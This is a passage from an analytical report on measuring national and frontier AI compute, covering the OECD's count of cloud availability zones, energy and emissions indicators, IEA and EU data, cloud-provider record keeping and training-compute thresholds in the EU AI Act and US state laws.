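
### The same grade for eight chips and for 50,000

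Each availability zone gets the grade of its best chip, regardless of how many chips it has. Suppose two countries have one zone each, and a provider has installed a single server with eight H100s in the first and 50,000 H100s in the second. Both zones are Tier 1, even though the second has 6,250 times as many chips and a developer there might train a large model that would take centuries to train in the first.

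The difference can be even larger when the zones have different chips. If the first zone had eight A40s and the second had 50,000 B300s, both would still have the same grade, even though the second would be more than 90,000 times as fast by Nvidia's ratings.

For its headline indicator, the OECD divides the number of a country's zones in each tier by the country's total number of zones. Both imaginary countries therefore have 100% of their zones in Tier 1. A third country with 40 zones, 20 of them in Tier 1, has only 50%, although it may have far more compute than the other two together. If a provider opens five more zones there with ordinary servers for websites, the share falls to 44%, even though the country has gained computing capacity.

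The share is therefore best read alongside the number of Tier 1 zones. The OECD hopes its method will inform strategies both for scaling out and for scaling up, but the number of zones reflects only scaling out. If a government encourages providers to open in several cities, each opening adds a zone, but the count stays the same if a provider enlarges one site from 1,000 chips to 100,000.

The OECD partly makes up for this with a second indicator, which counts the zones where each chip model is available. These figures would show when the B300 first reached a country, which the tiers would not. For an overseer, a list of the places where anyone can rent the newest chips is probably the most useful thing in the dataset. The overseer would at least know where to ask, but not whether a place has eight of those chips or 50,000.

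### The providers that are missing

The software now covers seven providers: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States; Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu from China; and Exoscale, a small European company based in Switzerland. The October 2025 method called for nine. The OECD doesn't explain the reduction, but automation is a likely reason, because each provider's API works differently and needs its own code. The OECD also doesn't say what share of the market the seven hold, and the 70% figure can't be applied to the current data because it describes the earlier list.

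OVHcloud, a French provider many times the size of Exoscale, is not among the seven providers counted. The OECD names Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave among the providers it will add. Leaving out Huawei also excludes its Ascend chips, China's main alternative to Nvidia's, which appear in none of the tiers. The figures are therefore probably too low for China and for other countries where Huawei rents out machines.

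The OECD's sample also leaves out CoreWeave, one of a group of newer companies, often called neoclouds, that specialise in renting out AI chips. Neoclouds account for a small share of all cloud spending because they sell little else, but they have a much larger share of the AI chips for rent. A sample of providers that covers most of the cloud market can therefore miss a lot of its AI compute. CoreWeave's customers include OpenAI, so the omission matters for frontier models as well as for small users.

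Such omissions are hard to spot in the data. If a small country's only AI data centre belongs to a neocloud, the dataset shows the country as having no chips, just as it would if there really were none, rather than marking the figure as unknown. A planner with local knowledge would notice the mistake, but someone in Paris or Washington comparing 40 countries might not.

The number of Tier 1 zones will jump when the OECD adds the missing companies' data. The OECD already advises caution when comparing versions of the data, and says that its snapshots may pick up changes late. It will be some time before anyone can use the series to measure growth.

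### What the method has in its favour

The OECD claims four advantages over the alternatives: reliability, available data, transparency and limited cost. These advantages are considerable because few respondents to the 2022 survey measured their compute regularly and companies are reluctant to disclose theirs.

A provider's catalogue is also fairly hard to falsify, because customers would soon complain if a company advertised H100s in Madrid and did not have them. Rerunning the software costs almost nothing, and a government that disputes its own result can check it against the same public source, which makes these figures easier to verify than most international statistics on AI.

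The catalogue is accurate because the provider wants customers to find the machines. But an organisation that wants to keep a cluster to itself can leave it out without lying to anyone, by not offering it for rent, and this limits the catalogue's use for oversight.

### From a count to a score

On 19 February 2026 the OECD (2026) published *The OECD.AI Index*, which scores countries on how far they have implemented the organisation's AI recommendation. The index's 28 indicators cover the recommendation's five policies for governments: investment in research and development, an inclusive ecosystem that enables AI, a suitable policy environment, skills and preparation for changes in the labour market, and international co-operation.

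Lehdonvirta and colleagues intended their count to supply data for the index, and Lucia Russo of the OECD worked on both. Compute belongs under the second policy, for which the index gives an infrastructure score. Several steps turn a list of zones into such a score. The OECD (2026) says in the foreword to the technical paper that the work involved making the data consistent, filling in missing values, normalising, weighting and adding up.

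Imputation replaces a country's missing value with an estimate, for example one taken from an earlier year or from similar countries. This is reasonable for a known gap, but it would not correct the false zeros that come from missing providers, because a zero is not recorded as a missing value.

Normalising converts indicators in different units to one scale, usually from 0 to 1. In a common version, the lowest country gets 0, the highest gets 1 and the rest fall in between. If three countries had 2, 10 and 50 Tier 1 zones, their scores would be 0, 0.17 and 1. The country scoring 0 would still have two zones, and the country scoring 1 might have far too few for its needs. From the scores alone, a reader can tell where a country stands relative to the others but not how many zones it has.

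If all 28 indicators were weighted equally, each would make up 3.6% of the total, so a country that went from the very bottom to the very top on compute would gain less than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unequal weights would change that figure, but any index with this many indicators dilutes each of them. This makes the index suitable for judging how a government is doing across the whole of AI policy, but poorly suited to drawing attention to a very large compute cluster.

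The procedure can hide large differences in compute, as the published scores show. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on national control over AI, compares France and the United States with the median of the 38 countries in the index. On infrastructure, the United States scores 0.72, France 0.61 and the median country 0.49, so France is slightly closer to the United States than to the median. Yet the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power, according to the April 2025 estimate.

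The infrastructure score probably includes much besides AI chips, and a country can have excellent networks without a large cluster, so the index is not wrong. Tran also warns that differences from the median are not absolute gaps in resources. But a minister who read the scores as amounts of compute would badly underestimate the American lead.

The jobs and skills scores in the same comparison are more helpful to a planner. The United States and France both score 0.39, the median, so the United States has the most compute but is average on jobs and skills. An index that covers both can show this kind of imbalance, which a count of chips would miss.

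Tran writes mainly about what institutions can do with their resources, and the argument applies to oversight as much as to planning. The index records resources and formal policies, but not whether a public body can evaluate a system independently, get a fault corrected or switch to another supplier. By this reasoning, a government could raise its infrastructure score by attracting a new data centre without becoming any better able to supervise what happens inside it.

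The index is also limited by its reference year, 2024, which was before Nvidia began shipping the B300. It covers only OECD members, so China, which by the same estimate had the second-largest share of AI supercomputing power, has no score. The count of cloud zones does include China, which makes the raw data more useful than the index to anyone concerned with frontier models.

### The missing quantity

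The OECD knows that its count lacks a measure of scale, and it plans to add energy consumption and estimates of data centre capacity. Energy figures would distinguish the two imaginary zones. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so eight draw up to 5.6 kilowatts and 50,000 draw up to 35 megawatts, excluding cooling.

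## Measuring compute by its environmental footprint

The OECD was looking for figures on AI's energy use well before it counted cloud zones. Its paper *Measuring the Environmental Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Compute and Applications* appeared in November 2022, three and a half months before the blueprint. The same expert group produced both, working on the earlier paper with members of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative.

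Its aim was to help governments limit AI's harm to the environment, not to measure how much compute they had. But measuring a footprint involves quantities that the count of zones leaves out. One of these, electricity use, might serve as a rough measure of compute.

### Direct and indirect effects

The OECD separates direct environmental effects from indirect ones, a distinction it took from a report that Berkhout and Hertin wrote for it in 2001. Direct effects come from making, transporting, running and disposing of the equipment. Indirect effects come from what people do with AI, and can be good or bad.

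For each stage in the life of the equipment, the OECD suggests indicators and gives what estimates it could find.

| Stage | Main indicators | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Emissions; shares of renewable energy and recycled materials | About 15% of data centre emissions in 2015 |
| Transport | Emissions; share of low-carbon energy | Under 5% of an AI system's lifetime emissions, perhaps under 1% |
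| Operation | Electricity, emissions and water, in total and relative to computing energy | Data centres used about 1% of the world's electricity in 2020 |
| Disposal | Tonnes of waste; shares recycled and sent to landfill | Computing and communications equipment made up about 25% of electronic waste |

The OECD found AI-specific indicators only for the operation of computing equipment. The estimates for production and disposal cover computing equipment in general, because mining and recycling companies have no reason to record whether copper is used in AI servers.

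Even the general figures are hard to interpret, because the share of a company's emissions from its value chain, which includes suppliers, can rise without chips becoming much dirtier to make. Meta's share rose from 44% in 2017 to 99% in 2020, and Google's rose from 45% in 2016 to over 90% in 2020. The OECD says this is probably because both companies bought more clean energy, which reduced the emissions they reported from electricity and so increased the value chain's share.

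Data on water were even worse, with only a third to a half of operators compiling and reporting figures. Data centres use water directly, for cooling, and indirectly, through the power stations that supply them. The suggested indicators include withdrawal, consumption, litres per kilowatt-hour and the quality of discharged water. The unit given for the last is cubic metres, which must be an error because cubic metres measure volume.

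Indirect effects are even harder to measure. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that one of its systems had cut the energy needed for cooling at a Google data centre by 30 to 40%. But oil companies can use AI to find more oil, and online shops can use it to sell people more than they would otherwise buy. Savings can also disappear if greater efficiency makes a service cheaper and people use more of it, which economists call a rebound effect.

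The OECD cites three consulting firms' estimates of how far AI could reduce emissions: 4% by 2030 (PwC), 5 to 10% by 2030 (Boston Consulting Group) and 16% by 2025 (Capgemini). Consulting firms often don't publish their methods, so it is hard to tell why the estimates differ. Such indirect effects are useless as a measure of compute, because a small model that finds leaks in water pipes may reduce emissions more than a very large one that writes advertisements.

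### Five recommendations and a missing share

The OECD ends with five recommendations:

1. Agree on common terms, indicators and reporting requirements.
2. Collect more data from countries, companies and individual AI models.
3. Separate AI from other computing, or find a reasonable proxy for its share.
4. Look beyond the energy and emissions of running machines, to water, minerals, biodiversity and waste.
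5. Improve transparency and fairness between countries, since most of the research comes from rich ones while emerging economies are likely to bear more of the damage.

These recommendations are sensible, but they are addressed to governments, statistical offices, companies and universities alike, and they have no deadline. The third matters most for measuring AI compute, and the report itself had the least to offer on it.

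It gives two estimates of AI's share, both of which the blueprint later used. Google estimates that AI accounts for less than 15% of its energy use, and the anonymous cloud company's estimate comes to 7 to 10% of its business customers' spending on computing. AI's share of spending may differ from its share of electricity use, since AI chips are expensive and also draw a lot of power.

If one of these shares had held for every data centre in the world, AI would have used 14 to 38 terawatt-hours (TWh; one TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours) of the 200 to 250 TWh that data centres used in 2020. The top of that range is nearly three times the bottom, and the true figure could easily have been outside it because neither company was typical. The OECD also left out phones and other devices away from data centres, because nobody had established how much AI computing they did.

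### From power to energy to carbon

For a single facility, the calculation is simple:

energy = average power of the computing equipment × hours × power usage effectiveness

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total energy a facility uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1 would mean that no energy was used for cooling or lighting, or lost in the wiring. The Lefdal Mine Datacenter, in a former mine in Norway with cold seawater nearby, guarantees a PUE of 1.15. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates in *Energy demand from AI* (2025) that cooling uses about 7% of the electricity in efficient hyperscale data centres, the very large ones that cloud companies run, and over 30% in less efficient ones that other businesses run for themselves.

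For example, a facility whose computing equipment draws 4 megawatts (MW) on average and whose PUE is 1.25 draws 5 MW in all. Over 90 days, or 2,160 hours, it uses 4 × 2,160 × 1.25 = 10,800 megawatt-hours, or 10.8 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Multiplying the 5 MW by the PUE again would count the cooling twice.

Energy use also depends on the servers' average load. According to the IEA's April 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the load of AI servers repeatedly swings by more than half of their rated capacity within a second. A calculation that assumes they always run at their rated maximum would therefore overstate their energy use, perhaps by a lot.

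Carbon emissions equal the energy used multiplied by the grid's emissions per kilowatt-hour. If the grid emits 50 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, as one with mostly hydroelectric or nuclear power might, the 10.8 GWh cause about 540 tonnes of emissions. If it emits 600 grams, as one that burns a lot of coal might, they cause about 6,500 tonnes. The same chips doing the same work have a footprint 12 times as large on the second grid.

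The way a company accounts for its emissions can widen the gap further. Since 2017, Google has bought enough renewable energy each year to match its annual electricity use. The OECD points out that a data centre whose owner does this can still run on fossil fuels at night or on calm days. If the owner of the facility on the dirtier grid bought matching renewable energy, it could report almost no emissions from its electricity under one common accounting method and about 6,500 tonnes under another.

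Unit errors are also common. The OECD gives the information and communications industry's 2020 emissions as 700 metric tons, or 1.4% of the global total. It must mean 700 million metric tons, because the small facility in this example would emit most of 700 metric tons in three months, even on the clean grid.

### How well electricity tracks compute

Electricity use is a rough measure of compute, but it is better than carbon emissions because it depends on the machines and not on where their power comes from.

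The chips make the biggest difference. By Nvidia's ratings, an H100 can do about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each watt it draws, and the older V100 about 0.4 trillion. With the same electricity, a facility full of H100s could do over three times as much computing as one full of V100s. Estimates based on carbon emissions include both this error and the error from differences between grids. For the same emissions, a facility with H100s on the clean grid could do about 40 times as much computing as one with V100s on the dirtier grid.

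Comparisons over time are even less reliable. The OECD cites research by Masanet and colleagues, who found that the electricity use of the world's data centres rose by only 6% between 2010 and 2018, while their computing demand rose by 550%. Electricity use per unit of computing therefore fell by about 84%, so anyone using electricity to track compute over that period would have missed nearly all the growth.

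PUE doesn't correct for any of this, because it measures the efficiency of the building, not the chips. It can even get worse when a facility uses less electricity. Suppose the operator in the example installs more efficient servers that draw 3 MW instead of 4, and the power for cooling and everything else falls from 1 MW to 0.9. The facility now draws 3.9 MW instead of 5, but its PUE rises from 1.25 to 1.3. A government that rewarded operators only for a low PUE would penalise this one, even though it cut its electricity use by more than a fifth.

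So electricity works best for comparing facilities with similar chips in the same year. (Whether an electricity meter could reveal a large training run is a separate matter, which depends on what else the facility does.)

### What the IEA estimates

The world's data centres used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of global electricity use, according to the IEA. Their use had grown by 12% a year over the previous five years, after staying flat in the 2010s. In 2025 it grew by 17%, to 485 TWh.

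The IEA's central projection for data centre electricity demand in 2030 rose from 945 TWh in April 2025 to 950 TWh in April 2026. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reported in November that the figure is now roughly 1,000 TWh in the agency's Stated Policies Scenario. All three projections are well above the researcher Anders Andrae's forecast of 783 TWh for 2030, which the OECD quoted in 2022.

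*CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) takes the figure in its title from the same edition of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook*. If that rise also starts from 2025, emissions will grow by 70% while electricity use slightly more than doubles, because the average kilowatt-hour will emit about a sixth less CO₂. As with the single facility, a planner who tracked only carbon emissions would underestimate how fast the world's data centres are growing.

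The facility in the example is tiny compared with these totals. *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*, an account of the IEA's work in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, puts a conventional data centre at 10 to 25 MW and a large AI-focused one at 100 MW or more. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the IEA had counted 93 large "AI factories", data centres designed specifically for AI, with a combined projected capacity of around 50 GW. That averages about 540 MW each, over a hundred times the example, though some of these sites may not reach their projected capacity.

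The IEA comes closer than the OECD did to separating AI from other computing. In 2025 it divided servers into conventional and "accelerated" servers, which contain GPUs or similar chips. It projected that the electricity use of accelerated servers would grow by 30% a year to 2030, mainly because of AI, compared with 9% for conventional servers. In 2026 it gave figures for AI-focused data centres, whose electricity use rose by 50% in 2025 and should triple by 2030.

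Neither category matches AI use exactly. Accelerated servers also do other work, and some AI runs on ordinary processors. AI-focused data centres also contain storage and networking equipment, and ordinary ones may contain a few racks of GPUs. The categories are still a big improvement on the two companies' estimates that the OECD had in 2022.

A more serious problem with using these figures to measure compute is that the IEA estimates electricity use mainly from equipment. The key input to its 2025 model is industry projections of how many servers manufacturers will ship, so converting the electricity estimates back into an amount of equipment would add no new information. For its newer figures on AI factories, however, the IEA tracks sites by satellite, which gives it some independent evidence.

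The IEA acknowledges that its figures are uncertain, including its estimate of how much electricity data centres use today. Its 2025 scenarios for data centre electricity use in 2035 range from about 700 TWh, if people adopt AI slowly and bottlenecks delay construction, to more than 1,700 TWh, if growth is fast.

National figures can be just as far apart, even for years that have already passed. The IEA projected that China's data centres would use 175 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, an increase of 170%, which implies a 2024 estimate of a little over 100 TWh. But the OECD had cited a Greenpeace estimate of 161 TWh for 2018 and a Chinese state research institute's figure of 200 TWh for 2020. China's use is very unlikely to have halved while its data centre industry grew. The OECD noted that the Chinese estimates might include 5G networks and bitcoin mining, which may explain most of the difference.

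By the same arithmetic, American data centres used about 185 TWh in 2024, 1.8 times as much as Chinese ones. In the estimate of AI supercomputing power for April 2025, the United States had about five times China's share. The two comparisons don't cover quite the same things, but the gap between them suggests that the electricity used by all data centres is a weak guide to AI compute.

Electricity use indicates even less reliably what people get out of AI. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling by at least a factor of ten each year. But people have also taken up video generation and AI agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer. The IEA therefore wants technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically.

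### What operators in the EU must report

The EU has made some of this disclosure compulsory. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, and a 2024 regulation that sets out the details, require operators to report every year on any data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed power for computing equipment, unless it serves only defence or civil protection. The first reports were due in September 2024. Member states can set stricter rules, and a 2023 German law set the threshold at 300 kilowatts.

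Operators report a site's floor area, installed power, total energy use, computing equipment energy use, water use, renewable energy, reused heat and data traffic. These are exactly the quantities that the calculation above requires, and they come from the site's operation, not from a model of server shipments. The facility in the example has 4 MW of computing equipment, so it would be well above the limit if it were in the EU.

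For anyone interested in AI, however, the scheme has three weaknesses.

The 2024 regulation has no field for AI workloads or for the number of accelerators, so the data reported under it do not separate AI from other computing. Operators report the capacity of their servers, but the test used to measure it was designed for ordinary processors, memory and storage.

The public sees only totals and averages for each country and for the EU. The European Commission and the member states keep the figures for individual data centres confidential, so a researcher can learn the average PUE in Spain but not how much electricity a particular site near Madrid uses.

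The data are also incomplete, since well under half of the data centres that should have reported in the first round did so, according to the Commission's first technical assessment in 2025. As more operators comply, the totals will rise even without new construction, much as China's share of the Top500 jumped when one operator decided to take part.

Some countries have an older and simpler source in electricity meter readings. Ireland's Central Statistics Office publishes the metered electricity use of data centres, which grew by 144% between 2015 and 2020. By 2021 it was 11% of all metered electricity in the country, according to the OECD. Meter readings don't depend on operators filling in a form, and they are probably the best national data available on data centres' total electricity use, but they don't show how much of it goes to AI either.

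### Duties for AI models, and the search for a standard

Since August 2025, a second EU law, the AI Act, has required companies that release new general-purpose AI models in the EU to record each model's known or estimated energy consumption in its technical documentation. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice give the energy used for training in megawatt-hours. Companies with models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, and some open-source models are exempt.

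These figures cover only AI, so they avoid the main problem with data-centre reports. But companies have to provide them only when the authorities request them, and don't have to publish them. The figures also relate to a model rather than a place. If a company trained a model in Texas and released it in France, the energy use would appear in the model's documentation but not in any European country's total.

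A company that does not know how much energy its model used is allowed to estimate it from the computing resources. This is reasonable for developers who rent their machines and never see the electricity bill. But it means some energy figures will be calculated from compute, and those cannot serve as a check on what a company says about its compute.

| Source | Is reporting compulsory? | How complete is it? | Does it separate AI? |
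|---|---|---|---|
| EU data-centre reports | Yes, from 500 kilowatts | Under half of eligible sites in the first round | No |
| EU documentation of AI models | Yes, with some open-source exemptions | One model at a time, for the authorities only | Yes, but not by country |
| Irish metered electricity | Does not depend on operators' reports | Good, for one country | No |
| IEA estimates | No | The whole world, but mostly modelled | Partly, by type of server or site |
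| Companies' environmental reports | Mostly voluntary in 2022 | Varies widely | Rarely |

In 2022 the OECD recommended common standards, which would make such figures easier to compare, but progress has been slow. *Measuring what matters* (2025), a review by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technology, found substantial inconsistencies in how researchers and companies measure the stages of AI's life cycle, and found that they still relied widely on indirect estimates of energy use. The OECD plans to add energy consumption to its count of cloud zones, which would help, but it has not yet done so.

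Some standards do exist, though they are voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to them. An international standard defines PUE. Another, ISO/IEC 21031 of 2024, gives a formula for the carbon intensity of software in general:

carbon intensity = (energy × grid emissions per unit of energy + emissions from making the hardware) ÷ units of service

The unit of service might be one user or one request. The formula improves on PUE by including the hardware and rewarding more efficient programs. But the result is a rate, so if a chatbot company doubles its machines, electricity and users, its score stays the same even though it has twice as much compute.

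## The oversight view: watching compute and setting thresholds

The OECD and the IEA collect their figures mainly to help governments plan. Another group of researchers wants governments to use compute to find out who is building frontier models, to steer that work and, if necessary, to stop it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest statement of this view. Its 19 authors included OpenAI staff, researchers at several universities and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Heim had contributed to the OECD's blueprint a year earlier.

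### Why watch compute

To make an AI model, developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can oversee compute much more effectively than data or algorithms. Anyone can copy a dataset or a trained model, but a chip is in one place at a time, and someone has to manufacture, ship and power it.

Large-scale compute is detectable because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of electricity. It is also excludable, meaning a supplier can keep people from using it. A chip company can refuse to sell and a cloud provider can close an account, but nobody can take back a model once its weights are on the internet. Compute is quantifiable, since a developer can count chips and hours. Only a few firms supply it. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced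 ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. A government could influence nearly all the advanced AI chips made outside China if these firms cooperated.

This is a strong argument, but a large computing system that can be detected may still go unnoticed. LineShine was probably the world's fastest supercomputer for some time before its operator entered it on the Top500. And someone who finds a large data centre still doesn't know what its chips are being used for.

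The claim that compute is easy to measure can be right even though the OECD found measurement hard. The OECD's experts could not agree on a single unit, and only about a quarter of the people who answered their question had proper tools for measuring compute. Adding up every kind of machine in a country is hard, and many of the machines are in universities and small firms. A developer can much more easily work out what went into one training run, because it chose the chips and pays for every hour.

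The argument also depends on compute having a large effect on what a model can do. Sastry and colleagues cite research showing that general performance improves predictably as developers use more compute, though sceptics doubt that the link is close enough to base rules on. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a small, specialised model could be dangerous without using much compute, and that close monitoring could expose trade secrets, invade people's privacy or concentrate power. They therefore recommend that governments leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone.

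### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues describe three things that governments could do with compute, and give examples of each.

Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. Governments could estimate companies' capabilities from public information about their compute, require developers and cloud providers to report large training runs, or keep an international register of AI chips. They could also monitor workloads in ways that protect customers' data.

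Allocation means influencing who gets compute and what they use it for. A government could subsidise chips for research it considers beneficial, spread compute more evenly within or between countries, try to change the overall pace of progress, or join other governments in one large project.

Controls on compute could help enforce AI rules. Chip makers could limit how many chips a customer can connect, so that nobody could build a very large cluster from them. They could also build in a mechanism that lets an authority restrict a chip remotely. Several parties could share control of a cluster, so that a risky training run would need consent from all of them.

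These ideas range from routine statistics to technology that barely exists, and the authors disagreed about which were desirable. A government could adopt the reporting rules and reject remote control of chips, since neither requires the other.

Planning and oversight overlap most in allocation. Canada pays for researchers' access to supercomputers, which the OECD calls scaling out and Sastry and colleagues call allocation. The OECD's count of cloud zones also resembles their first suggestion for visibility, because both rely on public information. But the OECD collects that information by country, while an overseer wants it by company.

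The OECD held a public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI in 2024 and has adopted some of the vocabulary. In its account of the 2025 counting method, it calls its legal reason for recording location "compute governance". By this it means enforcing standards and managing access, which are enforcement and allocation in the terms above. It does not mention visibility there, although statistics could contribute most directly to that use.

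### What cloud providers could record

Many AI developers rent machines from cloud providers, so these providers are an obvious source of information about training runs. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed giving providers duties like those of banks, which must check who their customers are, keep records and refuse some transactions.

Under the proposal, providers would help protect models from theft, record how much compute each customer uses, verify customers' identities and some of their claims, and in some cases cut off customers who break the rules. They would also report to the authorities where the law required it.

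Providers already have much of the necessary information. Their billing information covers who is renting chips, how many and for how long, and they can also see how heavily the machines are being used. Heim and colleagues argue that a provider could use this information to identify the type of workload and how much compute it has used, probably without reading the customer's code or data. A training run typically keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while the load from inference rises and falls with the number of users.

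Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days, or 28.8 million chip-hours. Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the customer could have performed at most about 1.03 × 10²⁶ of these operations. At 40% of the rated speed, which is reasonable for a large training run, the total would be 4.1 × 10²⁵. The provider could use billing records alone to rule out a 16-bit run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but it would need records of how heavily the chips were used to say much more.

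According to Heim and colleagues, providers could not yet check what data a customer had trained on, or whether the customer had tested the model for a particular danger, without direct access to code and data. The researchers hope that "confidential computing", a set of techniques for processing data while keeping it hidden from the machine's owner, will one day let customers prove such things without revealing anything else.

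Records from a single provider can also be misleading. A developer could train a model on one provider's computers for a month and then move the half-trained model to another provider. Each provider would record half the run, and neither would know that the total had crossed a threshold unless someone combined their records.

The largest developers pose a more basic problem because several of them run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with a cloud company. Heim and colleagues therefore treat a company that supplies compute to its own researchers as a provider too. Google, for example, would have to keep records on itself much as it would on a customer. This closes a loophole, but the record keeper is no longer independent of the developer, so the records are weaker evidence about the companies an overseer most needs to monitor.

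The two proposals together require four kinds of data about each large cluster:

- who controls it, including the owner, the operator and the customer, who may be three different companies;
- its size, in chips of each type, and how the chips are connected;
- the type of workload, above all whether it is training or inference;
- the compute that each training run has consumed so far.

The OECD's count of cloud zones provides almost none of this information, because it does not identify a cloud company's customers, even where it identifies the company.

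### Calculating the compute in a training run

A regulator who sets a limit on training compute has to say how developers should calculate that compute. There are two common methods, one based on the model and the other on the machines.

The model method starts with tokens, the words or parts of words into which a program divides text. For each token in the training data, the computer makes a forward pass, in which the model predicts what comes next, and a backward pass, which shows how to adjust each of the model's parameters (its weights and similar internal numbers). The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about four. So:

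training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024.

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) calculate the training compute of several unnamed models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another has 600 million parameters but trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly twice as much.

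The formula holds for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. Suppose such a model has a trillion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on the 40 billion. Using the full trillion by mistake would give 9 × 10²⁵, which is 25 times more. A threshold of 10²⁵ lies between the two, so a regulator needs to know more than a model's advertised size.

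The hardware method needs no information about the model:

training compute = number of chips × time × rated speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their rated speed that the chips achieve. With 16,000 H100s running for 66 days (5.7 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, the total is again about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Utilisation is usually the least certain of these numbers. At 30%, the same run would come to 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 50%, to 4.5 × 10²⁵. In one of the Commission's examples, it knew that a developer had used 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s but had to assume 50% utilisation. The rated speed also has to match the number format. An H100 is rated about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so mixing them up can double or halve the answer.

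The two methods are most useful together because their inputs can come from different sources. The developer knows the parameters and tokens, while a cloud provider knows the chips and hours. If a developer declares 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the provider's records show 16,000 H100s busy for 130 days instead of the expected 66, the regulator can ask what the other 64 days were for. There may be an innocent explanation, such as failed experiments, but the regulator could not have spotted the discrepancy from the developer's figure alone.

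Runs remain difficult to verify, especially when nobody has declared them. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats verifying both declared and undeclared runs as an open challenge and calls for standard methods of estimating compute for complex models.

### The rules so far

Governments have written rules that depend on how much compute a training run uses, how much revenue a company has, how fast a cluster is and how many chips go to a country.

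| Rule | What it counts | Main threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Compute used to train a model | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute, then company revenue | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million a year | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Training compute, then company revenue | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million a year | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
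| US Executive Order 14110 | Training compute and, separately, cluster speed | 10²⁶ operations; 10²⁰ operations per second | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US diffusion rule | Chips exported to a country | About 50,000 H100s for most countries | Withdrawn in May 2025, before companies had to comply |

The developer in the first section, with 10,000 accelerators that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, would reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days and the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290.

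### The EU: counting a training run

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Commission also uses 10²³ FLOP as a rough test for whether a model that generates text, speech, images or video is general-purpose.

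The threshold applies to any model released in the EU, regardless of where the developer is based or where the chips are, so the number of chips in each country is irrelevant to this rule.

Developers have to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that they will pass it. Because they reserve chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins. They report the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explain how they calculated it. If the estimate is below the threshold, they have to keep tracking the total, including after the model's release.

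Compute is a first filter, and the Commission can overrule the result. A developer can try to rebut the presumption with evidence that a model above the threshold is not among the most advanced, but the duties continue while the Commission considers the evidence. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model harmless. It can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

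The Commission's general rule for measuring training compute is that developers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

| Developers should count | Developers need not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
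| Training of earlier models whose weights the developer merges or reuses | Training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach this one |
| | Training of helper models, such as those that grade answers |

Synthetic data, which developers produce with an AI model instead of collecting it from people, can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One trillion of those tokens are the best of 10 trillion that the developer generated with a 400-billion-parameter model. Generation requires only forward passes, which take two operations per parameter for each token, so it took 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. All of this compute counts, including the compute used to generate the nine trillion discarded tokens, and the total of 1.43 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the threshold.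 But if the developer had made the synthetic data public, none of the generation compute would count, and the same model would be below the threshold.

The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. This reason makes sense for a developer who finds the data online, but much less for the company that generated it.

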